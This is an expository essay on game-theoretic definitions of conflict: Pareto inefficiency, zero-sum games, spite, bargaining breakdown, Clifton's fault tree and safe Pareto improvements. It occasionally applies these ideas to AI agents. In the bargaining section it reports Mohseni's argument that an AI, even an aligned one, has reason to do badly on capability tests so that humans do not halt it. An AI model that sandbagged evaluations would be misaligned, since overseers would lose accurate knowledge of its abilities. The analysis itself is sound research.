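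Whether an outcome is below the frontier also depends on the agents' preferences. In material payoffs, burning the stranger's money (case 5) is plainly a conflict. But if the actor has a spite weight of 0.5, burning the money raises its utility by 1.5, so it would be worse off doing nothing. In utilities, the outcome is then on the frontier unless we allow payments. If we do, the outcome is below the frontier and counts as a conflict, because both would be better off if the stranger paid 2 to be left alone. The stranger would save 3, and the actor's utility would rise by 3 instead of 1.5.

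A researcher who compares two agents therefore needs to fix the list of alternatives and the kind of payoff before looking at the results. Otherwise, one agent may appear more conflict-prone only because its games allowed side payments.

### Collective and Pareto dilemmas

*Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter. It models two foragers that start at a small food source and don't know about a larger one some distance away. Each forager has a fixed exploration rate, the probability that it takes a random step instead of heading for the best food it has found so far. A forager usually eats nothing while exploring, and foragers at the same source split the food, so the larger source is worth less to a forager that has to share it.

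Wolfe and Plotkin call a situation a collective dilemma if the foragers' combined payoff is lower than in some alternative, and a Pareto dilemma if each forager also gets less. They focus mainly on what they call strict dilemmas, where the foragers are at a Nash equilibrium and the alternative is another pair of exploration rates from which neither forager could gain by a small change.

In one example, the larger source is four steps away and worth 2.1 times as much as the smaller one. In one equilibrium, both foragers explore and their combined payoff is 9,357. If one explored while the other stayed at home, both would be better off and their combined payoff would be 11,082. This is a strict Pareto dilemma, much like mutual defection in case 2.

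Such cases are rare. Wolfe and Plotkin varied the distance, the size of the larger source and how much the foragers cared about the future. Depending on the last of these, 14.2% to 48.1% of combinations were strict collective dilemmas, but only 0.1% to 0.9% were strict Pareto dilemmas. When both foragers are exploring, one that stops gives up the larger source and has to live off the smaller one, so it benefits only if exploring was barely worthwhile for it.

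Wolfe and Plotkin call most strict dilemmas "conflicts of interest" because no stable alternative is better for both foragers. Given the same alternatives, these cases would not be conflicts under Hammond and colleagues' definition. But the foragers behave alike and earn the same amount at all of these equilibria. If they could toss a coin to decide who explores and who stays, each would expect half of the larger combined payoff. Every strict collective dilemma would then be a Pareto dilemma, and in the setting where the foragers care least about the future, the share of Pareto dilemmas would rise from 0.9% to 48.1%.

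Whether there is a Pareto dilemma also depends on which outcomes one judges. When Wolfe and Plotkin considered all stable pairs of rates, not just the Nash equilibria, and allowed any other pair as the alternative, they found a Pareto dilemma at practically every combination.

The distinction between collective and Pareto dilemmas is still useful for choosing a remedy. Wolfe and Plotkin let each forager change its exploration rate after learning that the other had found the larger source. Among strict dilemmas in which both foragers explored, this removed 45% to 100% of the Pareto dilemmas, but only 8% to 29% of the others. The percentages for Pareto dilemmas rest on only 6 to 11 cases in each setting, but the pattern makes sense because a forager needs no outside incentive to make a change that benefits it.

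### Severity and intent

Clifton concedes in a footnote that defining conflict as inefficiency doesn't distinguish particularly bad conflicts from cases in which agents bargained inefficiently but avoided catastrophe. Suppose the two countries in case 3 split the territory peacefully and each spend 1 on lawyers. They end up with 49 each when they could have had 50, so their settlement is a conflict under this definition, as is the war.

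Both distance measures rank the war as worse than the settlement. The war loses a total of 20 and the settlement loses 2, and their FLAW scores are 0.1 and 0.01. But FLAW also gives a score of 0.1 to two children who fight over ten sweets and crush two of them. Because it depends only on each agent's own preferences, we can't use it to show that a war matters more than a squabble. We can use lost total welfare, but only if we have a common unit for the war and the squabble. Neither measure includes people who are not players in the game, such as civilians killed in the war. Anyone who wants to single out catastrophic conflicts will need an outside scale, such as the number of deaths.

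The definition also does not depend on what the agents intended, so it covers the ruined fishery. It covers a more trivial case from Hammond and colleagues too, in which an AI assistant books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If enough people had such assistants, many would be unable to get a table even though restaurants were half empty.

Defining conflict this broadly is useful in practice. Hammond and colleagues describe GovSim, a test in which Piatti and colleagues (2024) had language models share a fishing lake, a pasture and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Someone relying on such models to manage a fishery would want to know this, whether or not the models were hostile.

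The same score doesn't necessarily measure hostility. A model that overfishes because it gains from each extra fish might never pay to destroy a stranger's money. The definition even covers honest mistakes. If two fleets agree on a quota that both believe is safe, and the stock collapses because they misjudged how fast fish breed, the outcome is still below the frontier. Hammond and colleagues discuss failures caused by incompetence separately, but their definition doesn't exclude them.

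The surrender (case 4) raises the opposite problem. No division of the territory would be better for both countries, so on the Pareto definition there is no conflict, however brutal the threat that produced the result. Yet Hammond and colleagues list coercion and extortion among their examples of conflict. If a victim pays a blackmailer to keep a secret, money changes hands but nothing is destroyed, so by their definition the blackmail is a conflict only if something is wasted, for example because the victim refuses and the blackmailer carries out a threat that hurts them both.

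One could defend the definition by saying that threats sometimes fail, so an agent who makes many of them will eventually cause real losses. This is plausible, but it means judging the agent by how it would behave towards other opponents, and the surrender itself would still count as peaceful.

### Which agent was conflict-prone

The same difficulty arises whenever we use outcomes to assess a single agent. A program that always defects in case 2 causes a loss of 4 when it meets a copy of itself. But when it meets a program that always cooperates, the outcome is on the frontier, so in a population of cooperators it would never take part in a conflict.

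Testing every agent against the same opponents makes the comparison fairer, but it can still give perverse results. Suppose one opponent is a country that demands the whole territory and attacks if refused. An agent that always surrenders will never fight a war with it, while an agent that defends itself will fight one every time. Judged by outcomes, the defender is more conflict-prone than the agent that surrenders, and each war counts against the defender as much as against the attacker.

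Sometimes neither agent's behaviour would have caused a conflict without the other's. Clifton notes that agents may commit to accepting only certain settlements before they know what others have committed to. If one country will go to war unless it gets at least 70% of a territory, and another will do so unless it gets at least 40%, their demands add up to 110% and they go to war. Either could have prevented it by demanding 10 percentage points less. Most people would say that the country demanding 70% was more to blame, but that judgement depends on a view of what is fair. Such a view can't be derived from the Pareto frontier, because a 70–30 split and an equal split both lie on it.

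## Why zero-sum games contain no conflict on the Pareto definition

Hammond and colleagues apply their definition only to mixed-motive games. Extending it to zero-sum games would add no cases of conflict, because every outcome in a zero-sum game is on the Pareto frontier.

### The proof

Suppose the payoffs in a game always add up to the same total. If one outcome Pareto-dominated another, at least one player would get more in it and nobody would get less, so its total would be higher. This is impossible, so no outcome dominates any other. The same is true of lotteries over outcomes, because their expected payoffs also add up to that total.

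The units of utility don't matter either. As the online essay *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* points out, multiplying one player's utilities by 100 doesn't change that player's preferences, but the sum is no longer constant. In the match (case 1), the outcomes would become (1000, 0) and (0, 10). Dividing the first player's payoffs by 100 before adding them makes the total constant again. Any change that helped one player without hurting the other would raise this total, so the proof still works.

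Some textbooks describe a class of two-player games called strictly competitive. In *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou define a game as strictly competitive if any change in the players' strategies either leaves both expected payoffs the same or raises one and lowers the other. Every outcome of such a game is therefore efficient. The class only looks wider than that of zero-sum games, because Adler and colleagues prove that any strictly competitive game becomes zero-sum if we rescale one player's payoffs and add a constant. The game theorist Robert Aumann had asserted this without proof.

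The result requires the definition to cover random choices as well as single actions. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) defines a "chess-like" game as a zero-sum game whose only outcomes are (1, −1), (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Football leagues, by contrast, usually award 3 points for a win and 1 to each side for a draw. Both teams would therefore do better on average to toss a coin for the win than to draw, as in Schelling's case of opposite rankings.

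### Three or more players

The proof works for any number of players, but it applies only to the whole group, not to subsets of it. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) includes an example called Odd One Out, in which three players each choose one of two actions, such as heads or tails. A player who differs from both the others wins 1, and if all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3.

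Suppose one player always chooses heads. If both the others choose tails, that player is the odd one out and takes everything. If they each chose heads three-quarters of the time, they would average 3/8 each, more than an equal share. But when Hughes and colleagues simulated two programs that each learned to raise their own payoff, the programs tended towards always choosing tails and earning nothing.

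Neither result is a conflict among the three players, because the stubborn player gains when the pair does badly and loses when they gang up successfully. But if we treat the stubborn player's behaviour as fixed and judge only the other two, they are in a social dilemma and both miss out on 3/8. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma. They found one in 54% of the 1,000 three-player games of this general kind that they generated at random.

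Adding a player can also make a conflict disappear. According to *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, any two-player game can be embedded in a three-player zero-sum game. In an experiment on the Prisoner's Dilemma (case 2), the third player could be the experimenter, who pays out a total of 6 if both subjects cooperate and 2 if both defect. Mutual defection saves the experimenter 4, so it is efficient for the three players.

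### Fair competition and fights to the death

Zero-sum games contain no conflict on the Pareto definition, which is an advantage if the aim is to exclude fair competition. A chess match counts as free of conflict based on its payoffs alone, so there is no need to examine the rules or what the players know about each other.

It is harder to accept that there is no conflict when two shipwrecked sailors fight over a plank that can hold only one of them. If each values surviving at 1 and drowning at 0, the possible outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both are Pareto efficient. Most people would readily call this a conflict, but the payoffs have the same structure as those of the match.

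Clifton accepts the corresponding result for war. The political scientist James Fearon gave disputes over indivisible goods as one explanation of why rational states fight. Clifton replies that when rational agents fight for this reason, fighting isn't inefficient for them. But in an appendix he lists indivisibility as a cause of inefficient outcomes when agents can't randomise. The two statements are consistent only if "inefficient" in the appendix means worse than a lottery the agents can't hold.

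The sailors' fight seems so terrible partly because we think somebody's death was avoidable. If they could have taken turns on the plank until a ship arrived, the game was not zero-sum, and the fight is a conflict under the Pareto definition. If one of them had to drown, the fight may have added nothing to the loss. Even so, the definition has a real defect, because it does not distinguish sailors who draw straws from sailors who try to drown each other, as long as the survivor is unhurt.

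### Adding the cost of fighting

Most fights hurt the winner too, or damage the prize. If two agents fight over a prize worth $d$ and fighting reduces each agent's welfare by $c$, they end up with $d - 2c$ between them instead of the $d$ they could have had. Each could therefore have received what it expected from the fight plus another $c$, which is 10 in the war (case 3). The outcome is below the frontier for any positive $c$, although the measured loss is small when $c$ is small.

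Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, argued that war is "dramatically nonzero-sum" because it hurts and not all of its losses are recoverable. He thought that people who cite war as an example of a zero-sum relationship haven't considered it carefully. He mentioned the dead and wounded, the precedent set by using gas or nuclear weapons, the weakening of both sides relative to other countries, and the colonial power that loses a subject whenever it kills an enemy soldier. Deterrence and surrender, he argued, would make no sense in a zero-sum setting. He accepted that some problems within a war can be treated as zero-sum, such as keeping codes secret or avoiding predictable routines.

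Schelling also described the reverse case, where two sides agree to settle a dispute by playing chess for the treasure or by sending out champions, as in David and Goliath. If the countries in case 3 played chess for the territory, a zero-sum contest would replace a war in which they lose 20. The Pareto definition classes the war as a conflict and the chess game as peaceful, as most people would.

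### When both sides want the other to lose

All this assumes that the countries are selfish. If both have the same spite weight $s$, the other side's loss offsets some or all of a country's own, and fighting changes its utility by

$$-c + sc = -(1-s)c.$$

The table shows what happens in case 3. The last column gives the smallest share of the territory that each country would accept instead of going to war.

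| Spite weight of each country | Utility from an equal split | Expected utility from war | Effect of choosing war | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | −10 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 20 | −5 | 46.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1.5 | −25 | −20 | +5 | 52 |

At a weight of 1, the countries' utilities add up to zero whatever happens. By the proof above, every outcome is therefore efficient, even one that leaves both countries in ruins. Side payments can't change this, since they leave the sum at zero. At weights above 1, both countries prefer the war to the split, so under the definition the peaceful settlement is a conflict and the war is not.

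The countries' interests are completely opposed whenever their weights $s_1$ and $s_2$ satisfy $s_1 s_2 = 1$, even if the weights aren't equal. With weights of 2 and 1/2, for example, the first country's utility is $x_1 - 2x_2$ and the second's is $x_2 - x_1/2$, which is −1/2 times the first.

A game can be zero-sum even if only one agent is hostile. Clifton describes "pure spite", in which an agent behaves as if it were minimising another agent's utility. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) gives each player one weight for its own material payoff and another for the other player's. Pure spite towards a selfish victim amounts to a weight of 0 on the agent's own payoff and −1 on the victim's. If an arsonist with these weights burns down the victim's house, the outcome is efficient.

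*Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* describes an adversary who wants to minimize two other players' total payoff, regardless of which of them gets more. Suppose the two are playing case 2 and the adversary's payoff is the amount by which their total falls short of 6. If they cooperate, the three payoffs are 3, 3 and 0. If the adversary spreads rumours that lead them both to defect, the payoffs are 1, 1 and 4. The total is 6 either way, so the three-player game contains no conflict on the Pareto definition.

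The measure becomes misleading well before the weight reaches 1, so the problem remains even if such extreme hostility is rare. Clifton considers it unlikely on the face of it that an agent would lose nothing from conflict, and Schelling doubted that a country would welcome the suffering of its enemy's people as much as the enemy deplores it. But at a weight of only 0.9, the war lowers each country's utility by just 1, and neither will accept less than 49.5% of the territory. The measured loss shrinks even though a settlement becomes harder to find. Rescaling the utilities doesn't help, since Gonczarowski and Segev's FLAW measure, which does this, still drops from 0.1 to about 0.005.

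Full spite also does not require hatred. *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* presents an evolutionary model by John Morgan and Kenneth Steiglitz in which, at the highest degree of spite, a strategy spreads according to how much more it earns than its opponents. A program rewarded only for its margin of victory has the same preferences as an agent with a weight of 1. Clifton suggests that training could create similar pressures by selecting AI systems that do best relative to their opponents.

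### Payoffs, outsiders' values or preferences

Measuring the loss in material payoffs would avoid the problem. The loss from the war in case 3 would then be 20, however the countries feel about each other. But this measure leaves out everything else agents care about. Two boxers who enjoy a match and go home bruised have both lost materially, so their match would count as a conflict even though neither regrets it. We could count their enjoyment and exclude only the pleasure each takes in the other's loss, but for some boxers that pleasure may be most of the enjoyment. Measuring material losses also misses harm that consists entirely of a transfer. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer* notes that theft only moves property from one person to another, though its effects on their utilities may be far from equal and opposite.

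Another definition uses the values of somebody outside the fight. In the introduction to *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a series of posts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) use "conflict" for conflict that is costly "by our lights". An example is a war that destroys resources people would have used to make things they value. The introduction, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, says they expect such wars usually to be costly for the AI systems too, but that this isn't logically necessary. They also consider a possibility they label "Conflict isn't Costly", in which there is no outcome that all the warring systems would prefer to fighting. Two systems with spite weights of 1 would be an example.

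Such a war is a loss by an outsider's values, but so are many outcomes that involve no conflict. If two AI systems peacefully divided a planet's resources and used them for things that no human values, people could lose as much as they would from a war. Outsiders can also benefit from a fight, as a country does when two of its enemies exhaust each other. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni narrow the standard by focusing on "unendorsed" conflict, which results from decisions that none of the humans the systems act for would endorse after suitable reflection. They admit that this definition is vague.

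Clifton's own post in the series keeps inefficiency as the test of costly conflict and treats hostility as a separate quantity, which he calls "conflict-prone preferences". Besides spite, these include a taste for risk and unforgivingness, in which an agent would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Such preferences make fighting more likely by reducing the range of outcomes that agents prefer to it. Unlike spite, a taste for risk does not prevent the Pareto test from detecting the loss. A country that likes to gamble may prefer the war's even chance of winning 90 to a certain 50, but it would prefer the lottery's even chance of 100 to both.

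This approach produces two results and no rule for combining them, so it can't place a selfish pair that often ends up at war and a spiteful pair that has never had the opportunity to fight on a single scale. Researchers would also have to infer the preferences from choices, which is harder than adding up losses. Still, measuring material losses and hostility separately seems the best way to compare agents, because each measure supplies information that the other lacks.

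Suppose two pairs of countries fight the war in case 3, and each pair loses 20 in material payoffs. The countries in the first pair are selfish and fight only because neither trusts the other to honour a lottery. Those in the second pair have spite weights of 1.5. A reliable way of enforcing the lottery would end the first war but not the second, because each spiteful country expects a utility of −25 from the lottery and −20 from the war.

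## Conflict as the breakdown of bargaining

Conflict can also be defined as the failure of bargaining when an available settlement would have been better for all parties. What each party gets if bargaining fails is called the disagreement point. In the war (case 3), the disagreement point is fighting. In a pay dispute it may be a strike, and in a lawsuit it is a trial.

Political scientists use this idea to explain war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders would fight when both sides know beforehand that fighting brings losses. The two sides could have agreed to whatever division of the territory the war produces and avoided those losses.

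### The bargaining range

In case 3, a selfish country expects 40 from war, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than 40. Its rival also needs more than 40, which leaves less than 60 for the first country. The splits that both prefer to war are therefore those that give each country between 40 and 60.

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Suppose country A wins with probability $p$, and war costs the two countries $c_A$ and $c_B$, measured as shares of the territory's value. A prefers a share $x$ to war if $x > p - c_A$, and B prefers the remainder if $1 - x > 1 - p - c_B$. Both conditions hold when

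$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

The range is $c_A + c_B$ wide, or 20 points in case 3, which is also the surplus that fighting destroys. As long as fighting destroys some surplus, the range isn't empty. A stronger army gets a country better terms but doesn't remove the possibility of a deal. If A's chance of winning were 80%, the range would move, and a deal would give A between 70 and 90 points.

This contradicted a common view that rational states sometimes face a deadlock, in which no agreement would satisfy both. Fearon argued that an explanation of war must show why the states didn't take a deal that both would have preferred, not only that a state expected to gain from war or that no world government stood in its way. His result assumes that both sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory, that neither likes risk for its own sake, and that they can divide the territory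 however finely they want. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the last two assumptions are unnecessary, because a lottery with the same odds as the war would always be better for both than fighting.

### Why bargaining fails

One explanation for why bargaining breaks down is that each side knows things about its own strength or determination that the other doesn't, and has a reason to hide or exaggerate them. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan could not use this knowledge to get better terms, because Russia had no reason to believe boasts, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

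*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) describes a similar problem between humans and AI. If humans would halt an AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to do badly on tests of its ability. In Mohseni's model this is true even of an AI that shares human values, so concealment is not evidence of hostility.

Powell accepts that hidden information matters but thinks it explains some wars poorly. In long civil wars, the fighters usually understand each other well after a few years but keep fighting. In the 1930s, Britain was at first unsure what Hitler wanted, and it went to war after becoming more confident that it knew. In the standard models, learning the truth should have led to a settlement.

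Powell's alternative explanation is that states can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose the territory in case 3 yields 100 every year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of this and give the rest to the winner. With even chances, each country expects 40 a year from fighting now. But if A's chance of winning will rise to 80% next year, A will then expect 64 a year from war and accept nothing less. The most B can hope for in peace is therefore all 100 this year and 36 a year afterwards. If B cares enough about the future, it does better by attacking now. An equal split would give both countries 50 a year, but A can't bind itself to accept 50 once it could expect 64 from war.

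If A's chance were going to rise only to 70%, A would demand 56, and B would have no reason to attack because the remaining 44 is better than the 40 it would expect from attacking. In Powell's model, a sufficiently patient B attacks when $\Delta(1-d) > d$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in A's chance and $d$ is the fraction of the territory's value that war destroys. Here $d$ is 1/5, so the threshold is a rise of 25 percentage points.

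Mohseni applies the same reasoning to humans who can still halt the development of more capable AI. They may halt it because they can't hold an AI to the terms it accepts today once it is stronger, even if continuing could have been better for both sides.

An advantage to striking first also makes agreements hard to keep. If whoever attacks first in case 3 has a 55% chance of winning, each country expects 45 from a surprise attack, so only splits that give both at least 45 are stable. If the chance is above 60%, no split is stable, even though some split would be better for both than war, whoever attacks first. Fearon thinks such extreme cases are rare, and that first-strike advantages usually make war more likely by narrowing the range of stable splits.

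Bargaining can fail even when the parties know each other's strength and can make binding commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants arrange a meeting. The first time slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. The assistants are programs that can read each other's code, so one can be written to give way if the other always insists on its person's preferred slot. If each person expects the other's assistant to give way, both tell their own assistant to insist, and the meeting doesn't happen.

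A stronger ability to commit can make this worse, because agents may lock in incompatible demands, like the countries that insisted on 70% and 40% of a territory. They could instead promise to back down if their demands clashed. But the Center on Long-Term Risk points out in a research agenda that each might then expect the other to exploit the promise by demanding more.

### A taxonomy of causes

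Clifton arranges the causes of costly conflict in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the conditions that could produce it. The tree covers agents that maximise expected utility. Its main division separates failures that can happen in equilibrium from those that happen because agents misjudge each other's strategies.

| Branch | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In equilibrium | Private information that agents can't or won't disclose | Russia and Japan in 1904 |
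| In equilibrium | Inability to commit to a cooperative outcome | A rising country that can't promise restraint |
| In equilibrium | Indivisible stakes and no way to randomise | A holy site that neither side will share |
| In equilibrium | A bad equilibrium although a better one exists | Both players hunting hare in Stag Hunt |
| Out of equilibrium | Miscoordination | Two drivers in Chicken who each expect the other to swerve |
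| Out of equilibrium | Fear of opponents who punish cooperation | A program that always defects because a more cooperative one might provoke harsher treatment |

Clifton argues informally that the list is complete. When the agents know the whole game, the theorem of Kalai and colleagues guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists if they can commit conditionally and randomise together. So if every equilibrium is inefficient, they must lack one of these abilities. If they don't know the whole game, private information may be the cause, but only if they can't or won't reveal it. If an efficient equilibrium exists but they are in an inefficient one, they have settled on a bad equilibrium.

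The remaining possibility is that the agents are not in equilibrium. Either they have chosen strategies from different efficient equilibria, or at least one has chosen a strategy that belongs to no efficient equilibrium. Clifton thinks that an agent with access to conditional commitments would choose such a strategy only if it feared being punished for cooperating. He considers this implausible but possible.

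The categories overlap. Powell treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem, since the countries could hold a lottery if they trusted the loser to honour the result. The list also leaves out wars with irrational causes and wars that benefit leaders but harm their citizens. Fearon set both aside, although he considered them important in practice.

This account differs from Fearon's mainly by including miscoordination. According to Clifton, Fearon assumes that agents will reach an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Fearon thought it farfetched that two states would fail to coordinate in a game like Stag Hunt if that were their only problem, because they could talk. This is convincing when both sides want the same result, but less so for the two people arranging a meeting, since talking doesn't determine which of them should give way.

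### Which losses are breakdowns

Clifton's taxonomy applies to every inefficient outcome, so it includes mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma (case 2). A definition based on bargaining is narrower, because it requires that somebody make an offer or a demand and that the parties have an outside option, such as a war or a strike. Under this definition, two fleets that discuss quotas, fail to agree and then overfish are in conflict, but two fleets that ruin a fishery without ever discussing it are not.

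This definition fits ordinary usage better than the Pareto definition. It also excludes the match (case 1) and the price cut (case 7). But it excludes the burned money (case 5) too, unless the stranger had refused some demand, so it misses malicious destruction that has no further purpose.

The narrowness of this definition also depends on taking bargaining to mean explicit negotiation. In Mohseni's model, parties can bargain without negotiating explicitly, provided that each affects the other's payoff, and disagreement is what happens when they stop cooperating. On that reading, the fleets that never negotiate are already at their disagreement point, so the ruined fishery is a conflict. A researcher who wants the narrower definition would therefore need to require an actual offer or demand.

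### Coercion that works

The surrender (case 4) is the biggest problem for this definition. It counts as successful bargaining because one country threatened war, the other gave in, and nobody fought.

The problem arises even if the victim isn't unusually timid. Suppose B owned the whole territory until A threatened to invade. B would expect only 40 from a war, so it is better off handing over half of its land. Both countries then have 50, more than either expects from fighting, but B had 100 before the threat. Mohseni distinguishes the disagreement point from the "no-interaction baseline", meaning what each party would have had without the other. Bargaining guarantees B only its disagreement payoff of 40, far below its baseline of 100.

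Mohseni uses this gap to model humans dealing with an AI that doesn't care about them. Such an AI gives humans resources only to keep their help and to avoid the damage they could do. Suppose it could produce 90% of its output without them, and they could destroy 5% of its potential output in a conflict. It would then give up at most 15% of all resources. If humans needed 20% to live as well as they did before AI, any agreement the AI accepted would leave them worse off than before, even though no fight took place.

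Successful coercion should arguably count as conflict. Clifton lists both coercion and destructive conflict as failures of cooperation, although the inefficiency he identifies comes from carrying out threats. If only breakdowns in bargaining count, an agent that others are too afraid to resist will look peaceful.

But counting all successful threats as conflict would make the definition very broad. A country that deters an invasion by threatening to retaliate has coerced its neighbour, and a union that wins a pay rise by threatening to strike has coerced the employer. To exclude these cases, we would have to decide what each side was entitled to before the threat, and bargaining theory doesn't provide an answer. It seems better to reserve "conflict" for breakdowns, and to record separately who made threats and how far the settlement left each party below its baseline.

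### Measuring breakdowns

The simplest measure is the breakdown rate, the share of an agent's negotiations that fail. It is easy to observe but noisy. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If so, we can learn little from a single war about the countries that fought it. Even over twenty negotiations, agents with breakdown rates of 10% and 20% would average two and four failures, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

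The breakdown rate should also be read with the surplus lost per breakdown, because the two can move in opposite directions. In case 3, if war cost each country 30 instead of 10, the bargaining range would widen to 20–80, and a settlement would probably be easier to find. But each war would destroy 60 instead of 20, so even if the breakdown rate fell from 10% to 5%, the average loss per negotiation would rise from 2 to 3.

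Researchers can also track whether the parties' demands are compatible while they are still negotiating. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) does this with language models acting as drivers. In one example, the agents' claims added up to 1.05, slightly more than was feasible, and they reached agreement by reducing the total to 1.00. In another, the agents made increasingly incompatible demands and the talks failed. Confrontational language appeared in successful negotiations too, so tone alone didn't distinguish them from failures. These examples are only illustrative, but they suggest that it would be a mistake to score agents by how rude they are.

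A third measure is how narrow a range of settlements an agent accepts. This is more clearly a property of the agent itself, because a researcher can find the lowest settlement it will accept by making a series of offers. The offers should be private and final, since otherwise the agent may refuse a good one to look tough. The researcher also has to compare the result with what the agent expects to get from fighting. A selfish country with an 80% chance of winning will refuse anything below 70 because it is strong. If a country with an even chance refuses 45, it is demanding more than its position explains.

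The conflict-prone preferences described earlier narrow this range in different ways:

- **Spite.** If both countries in case 3 have a spite weight of 0.5, neither accepts less than 46.7, so the bargaining range shrinks from 20 points to 6.7.
- **Risk-seeking.** A country that likes to gamble might find the war's even chance of 90 or −10 as attractive as a certain 48. If both countries felt this way, only splits that gave each of them between 48 and 52 would be better than war. Fearon compares such leaders to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many, with Hitler as a possible exception.
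- **Unforgivingness.** A country that insists on 55 won't take 54. It can still settle with a selfish country, but two such countries will fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to make one. Clifton cites a model by Abreu and Sethi (2003) in which agents like this survive evolution because being more rational has costs of its own.

Two sides can still avoid war when the bargaining range is narrow. Two gamblers who know each other's minimum, for example, can still agree on 50 each. But a small error about the other side's strength, or a slightly excessive demand, is more likely to put an offer outside a narrow range than a wide one.

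### Safe Pareto improvements

Some researchers try to make breakdowns less harmful instead of less frequent. One approach is a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties tell their representatives to accept a lottery like the one in case 3 instead of going to war.

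*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) formalizes the idea by matching the outcomes of the original game with those of a new one. The new game is a safe Pareto improvement if the matched outcomes are never worse for anyone and at least one possible outcome is strictly better. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) uses the same approach to choose between games on behalf of two friends without predicting which equilibrium they will play.

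Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, work through a version of Chicken:

| Choices | Original game | New game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only Row dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Column dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

In the original game, Column can also concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0. Column would never do this voluntarily, since swerving is always better for it. In the new game, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both commit in advance to how they will act on each pair of answers. If only Row writes "dare", Row dares, Column concedes and Row pays Column 3, which leaves Row with 5 and Column with 3. If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash with probability 5/12 and swerve otherwise, for an average of −2 each.

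Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players' incentives are unchanged. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each player dares with probability 1/6 in either game, so both dare one time in 36. They clash just as often in the new game, but each clash harms them much less.

This is deliberate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes the approach as reducing the costs of conflict while committing to bargain as if those costs were unchanged. Lowering its demands would make an agent easier to exploit, and raising them would make bargaining more likely to break down. If the countries in case 3 replaced war with a lottery and then bargained as if failure were harmless, neither would accept less than 50, and the range of deals acceptable to both would shrink to a single point. They have to keep making the demands they would make if failure still meant war.

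A researcher who counted only failed agreements would therefore see no improvement, even though less surplus was lost. Under a strict application of the definition, however, a lottery that wastes nothing does not count as conflict, even though the countries failed to agree, because no settlement would have been better for both of them on average.

Another version protects agents against threats. Clifton describes designing an AI to respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulate clouds, as it would to a threat against what its overseer cares about. If the harmless threat is as effective and takes fewer resources to carry out, a blackmailer should prefer it. The AI would give in as often as before, but when it refused, carrying out the threat would do little damage.

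Agents must also agree on which improvement to use. DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that check whether their default choices lead to an inefficient outcome and, if so, switch to a better outcome that both accept. For example, the two people arranging a meeting could switch to the third slot. Under certain assumptions about what players expect of each other, no player loses by using programs that guarantee it at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome. That payoff is 1 in the meeting example but 0 in case 3, because handing over the whole territory is efficient. The guarantee therefore does not help countries that already expect 40 from war.

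Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that safe Pareto improvements exist for almost every game that isn't constant-sum if the players can also sell an outside party a contract whose value depends on the result. Their approach assumes that players treat two games with the same incentive structure in the same way. This assumption may fail if players know in advance that a breakdown will be less harmful, because they then have a reason to start with higher demands, much as insurance can encourage people to take risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to take part only if doing so doesn't encourage the other side to demand more, but how agents would apply this condition is an open question.

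## Judging inefficiency before or after the gamble

Bargaining often breaks down because one side gambles that the other will give in. If the gamble fails, both may end up worse off than under a settlement they could have reached, even though the gambler made the best choice given what it knew. Whether the loss counts as avoidable depends on when we judge it, before or after the facts come out. Clifton defines costly conflict as ex post inefficiency, so he judges it afterwards.

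### A gamble on the other side's costs

Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A 10. It would cost B either 5 or 35, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A tough B (cost 5) therefore expects 45 from war, and a weak B (cost 35) expects 15. A makes one final offer, which B accepts if it is at least as good as war.

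| A's offer to B | If B is tough | If B is weak | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | B accepts, A keeps 55 | B accepts, A keeps 55 | 55 |
| 15 | War, A expects 40 | B accepts, A keeps 85 | 62.5 |

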